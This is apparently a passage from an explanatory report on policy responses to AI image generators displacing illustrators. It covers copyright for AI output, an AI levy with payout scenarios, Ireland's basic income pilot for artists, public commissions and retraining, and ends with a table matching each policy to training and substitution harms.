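Nobody knows how often the voters are wrong. The accuser won every completed bet among the interviewees, which could mean that accusers choose their targets well or that voters rarely acquit. Most of the interviewees were accusers or intermediaries. The method also takes too long to use for every commission. Sharing sketches and layered files as the work progresses takes less time, although people can fake those too.

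### Refusing copyright to AI output

In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt isn't enough to make someone the author of the result, though a person can own the parts she adds or arranges. Other countries may differ; a Beijing court protected an AI-generated picture in 2023 because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts.

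In theory, this rule gives commercial buyers a reason to hire people. A toy company whose main character came straight from a generator might be unable to stop a rival from copying it. Our publisher has less to worry about, because copyright still protects the novel's text and few rivals want the same cover.

A client can also get some protection by paying a person to rework the picture, which might turn a £600 commission into a £150 repair job. Because others may freely reuse unprotected AI pictures, the rule could even add to the supply of free alternatives to human work.

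There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Buyers on the stock site chose AI images in large numbers, but they license pictures without owning the copyright anyway, so their choices are a poor test. The rule probably helps character designers more than illustrators of short-lived adverts.

### An AI levy

An *AI levy* is a charge on AI products or revenue, paid into a fund for creators. Many European countries already charge a levy on devices that people use to copy music and films, and collecting societies distribute the money. Open Future's proposed AI levy would apply only to models trained on publicly available content, whereas a levy aimed at lost work would also cover a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures. Germany's proposal is closer to a levy on lost work because it would link payment to AI output that competes with human work.

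A realistic levy wouldn't bring back many commissions. In the earlier book-cover example, most of the £50 cost of trying AI is staff time, so a 3% charge on the software would add only pennies.

The levy would mainly transfer money and, as with a training fund, its effects would depend heavily on who receives the money. If image generators earned $5 billion a year, a 3% levy would raise $150 million.

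| Who receives the money | Our illustrator gets | A new graduate with no pictures online gets |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of two billion training pictures, equally | $3 for her forty pictures | Nothing |
| 100,000 working illustrators, equally | $1,500 | $1,500, if he counts as working |
| The 10,000 who can show the largest losses | $15,000 or nothing | Probably nothing |

The first option compensates for copying. The last fits substitution harm best, but artists would find it very hard to prove their losses because they often don't know why a client stopped hiring them. Equal payments are simpler, but a fully booked illustrator would receive as much as one with no work.

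Companies could reduce what they owe under a levy on AI revenue. If a chatbot also makes pictures, one subscription fee covers both, and somebody has to decide how much of it is subject to the levy. Free models that people run on their own computers produce no revenue to charge. Developers may also pass the cost to customers, including artists who use AI themselves.

### Income support, public commissions and retraining

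The most direct way to replace artists' lost income is to pay them, and Ireland has tested this. From 2022, its government paid 2,000 artists €325 a week, or €16,900 a year, for three years. It chose them at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and followed a control group of 1,000 who weren't chosen. Comparing the two groups gives stronger evidence than a survey of grant winners, because the groups should have been similar at the start.

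The consultancy Alma Economics evaluated the pilot for the government in 2025. Recipients' income from the arts rose by more than €500 a month on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They also relied less on welfare payments. Alma estimated the net cost at about €72 million, after extra tax and lower welfare spending, and the benefit to society at about €100 million, or €1.39 for every euro spent. The government has since committed to a successor scheme.

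The €1.39 return depends on valuing the improvement in recipients' wellbeing at nearly €80 million. Without that, the scheme cost far more than it returned. Wellbeing is worth counting, but €325 a week would probably improve it for almost any group of people on low incomes. The pilot also didn't test whether the payments offset losses to AI, because artists qualified whether or not AI competed with them. Paying all of the roughly 8,000 eligible applicants would have cost around €135 million a year before any savings.

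Public commissioning replaces lost work as well as lost income. A council that spends £1 million on illustrations for schools and libraries can pay for more than 1,600 commissions at £600 each. The US government's Federal Art Project employed thousands of artists during the Depression, and France has long set aside 1% of the cost of many public buildings for art. But officials would choose the artists, and a council may want murals when the people losing work are logo designers.

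Retraining helps only if the new skill keeps its value. An illustrator who learns to use AI may face the same falling prices as everyone else who learned it. Hasan calls this problem the adoption bind. Training for a different occupation could restore her income, but there would be one fewer illustrator.

### The case against protecting artists

Protecting one occupation from cheaper competition costs its customers money. Banning AI portraits in the invented market would return $28,000 a year to human artists, but existing customers would lose $17,200 in savings and another 800 people would go without a portrait. Some of the people harmed would be creators, such as a first-time novelist who can't afford £600 for a cover, or someone with an idea for a game who can't draw. According to Waikar, Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers gained too much for their findings to support a ban on AI in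 creative goods.

One reply is that small, dull jobs train beginners. An illustrator may need years of cheap covers before she can paint an excellent one, and no single client has much reason to pay for that training because later clients will get most of the benefit. If AI replaces that work, there may be too few experienced artists later, which is a problem if people still want them in ten years. But this concern supports paying for apprenticeships or first commissions, which is much cheaper than protecting every job.

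Another reply is that art has value beyond what its buyer pays. A mural or a picture book can matter to people who never bought it. This argument is weaker for a stock photo of a tennis ball, and most of the measured losses are in commercial work of that kind. The argument therefore supports public commissions better than it supports a rule covering all pictures.

The most convincing reply is that artists bear all the losses from a change that benefits others. If customers and AI companies gain more than artists lose, they could compensate the artists and still be better off, but in practice they don't. A levy or income support would share some of the gains while leaving cheap pictures on sale. Translators and call-centre workers could fairly ask for the same. Artists can answer that developers built the product from their work, but translators can often say that too, and that argument is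 about training rather than lost commissions. Supporting anyone who loses work to AI would avoid having to decide who counts as an artist.

### Which harm each policy reaches

| Policy | Training harm | Substitution harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | Yes | Only if generators become worse, later or dearer |
| Opt-out | Partly, for owners who opt out and are obeyed | Very little |
| Disclosure of training data | Indirectly, by helping owners to claim | No |
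| Voluntary or collective licences | Yes, for owners who are included | No |
| Statutory payment for training | Yes, but owners can't refuse | No |
| Union contracts | Partly, through consent and notice rules | Yes, for members and the employers who sign |
| AI labels and filters | No | Partly, where buyers prefer human work |
| Upload limits and platform bans | No | Partly, on that platform |
| Live-drawing checks | No | Partly, by protecting the price of human work |
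| No copyright in AI output | No | Perhaps, where clients need exclusive rights |
| AI levy | Only if owners of training works receive the money | Yes, as income for those who qualify, but few jobs return |
| Basic income for artists | No | Yes, as income |
| Public commissions | No | Yes, for the artists chosen |
| Retraining | No | Partly, if the new skill pays |
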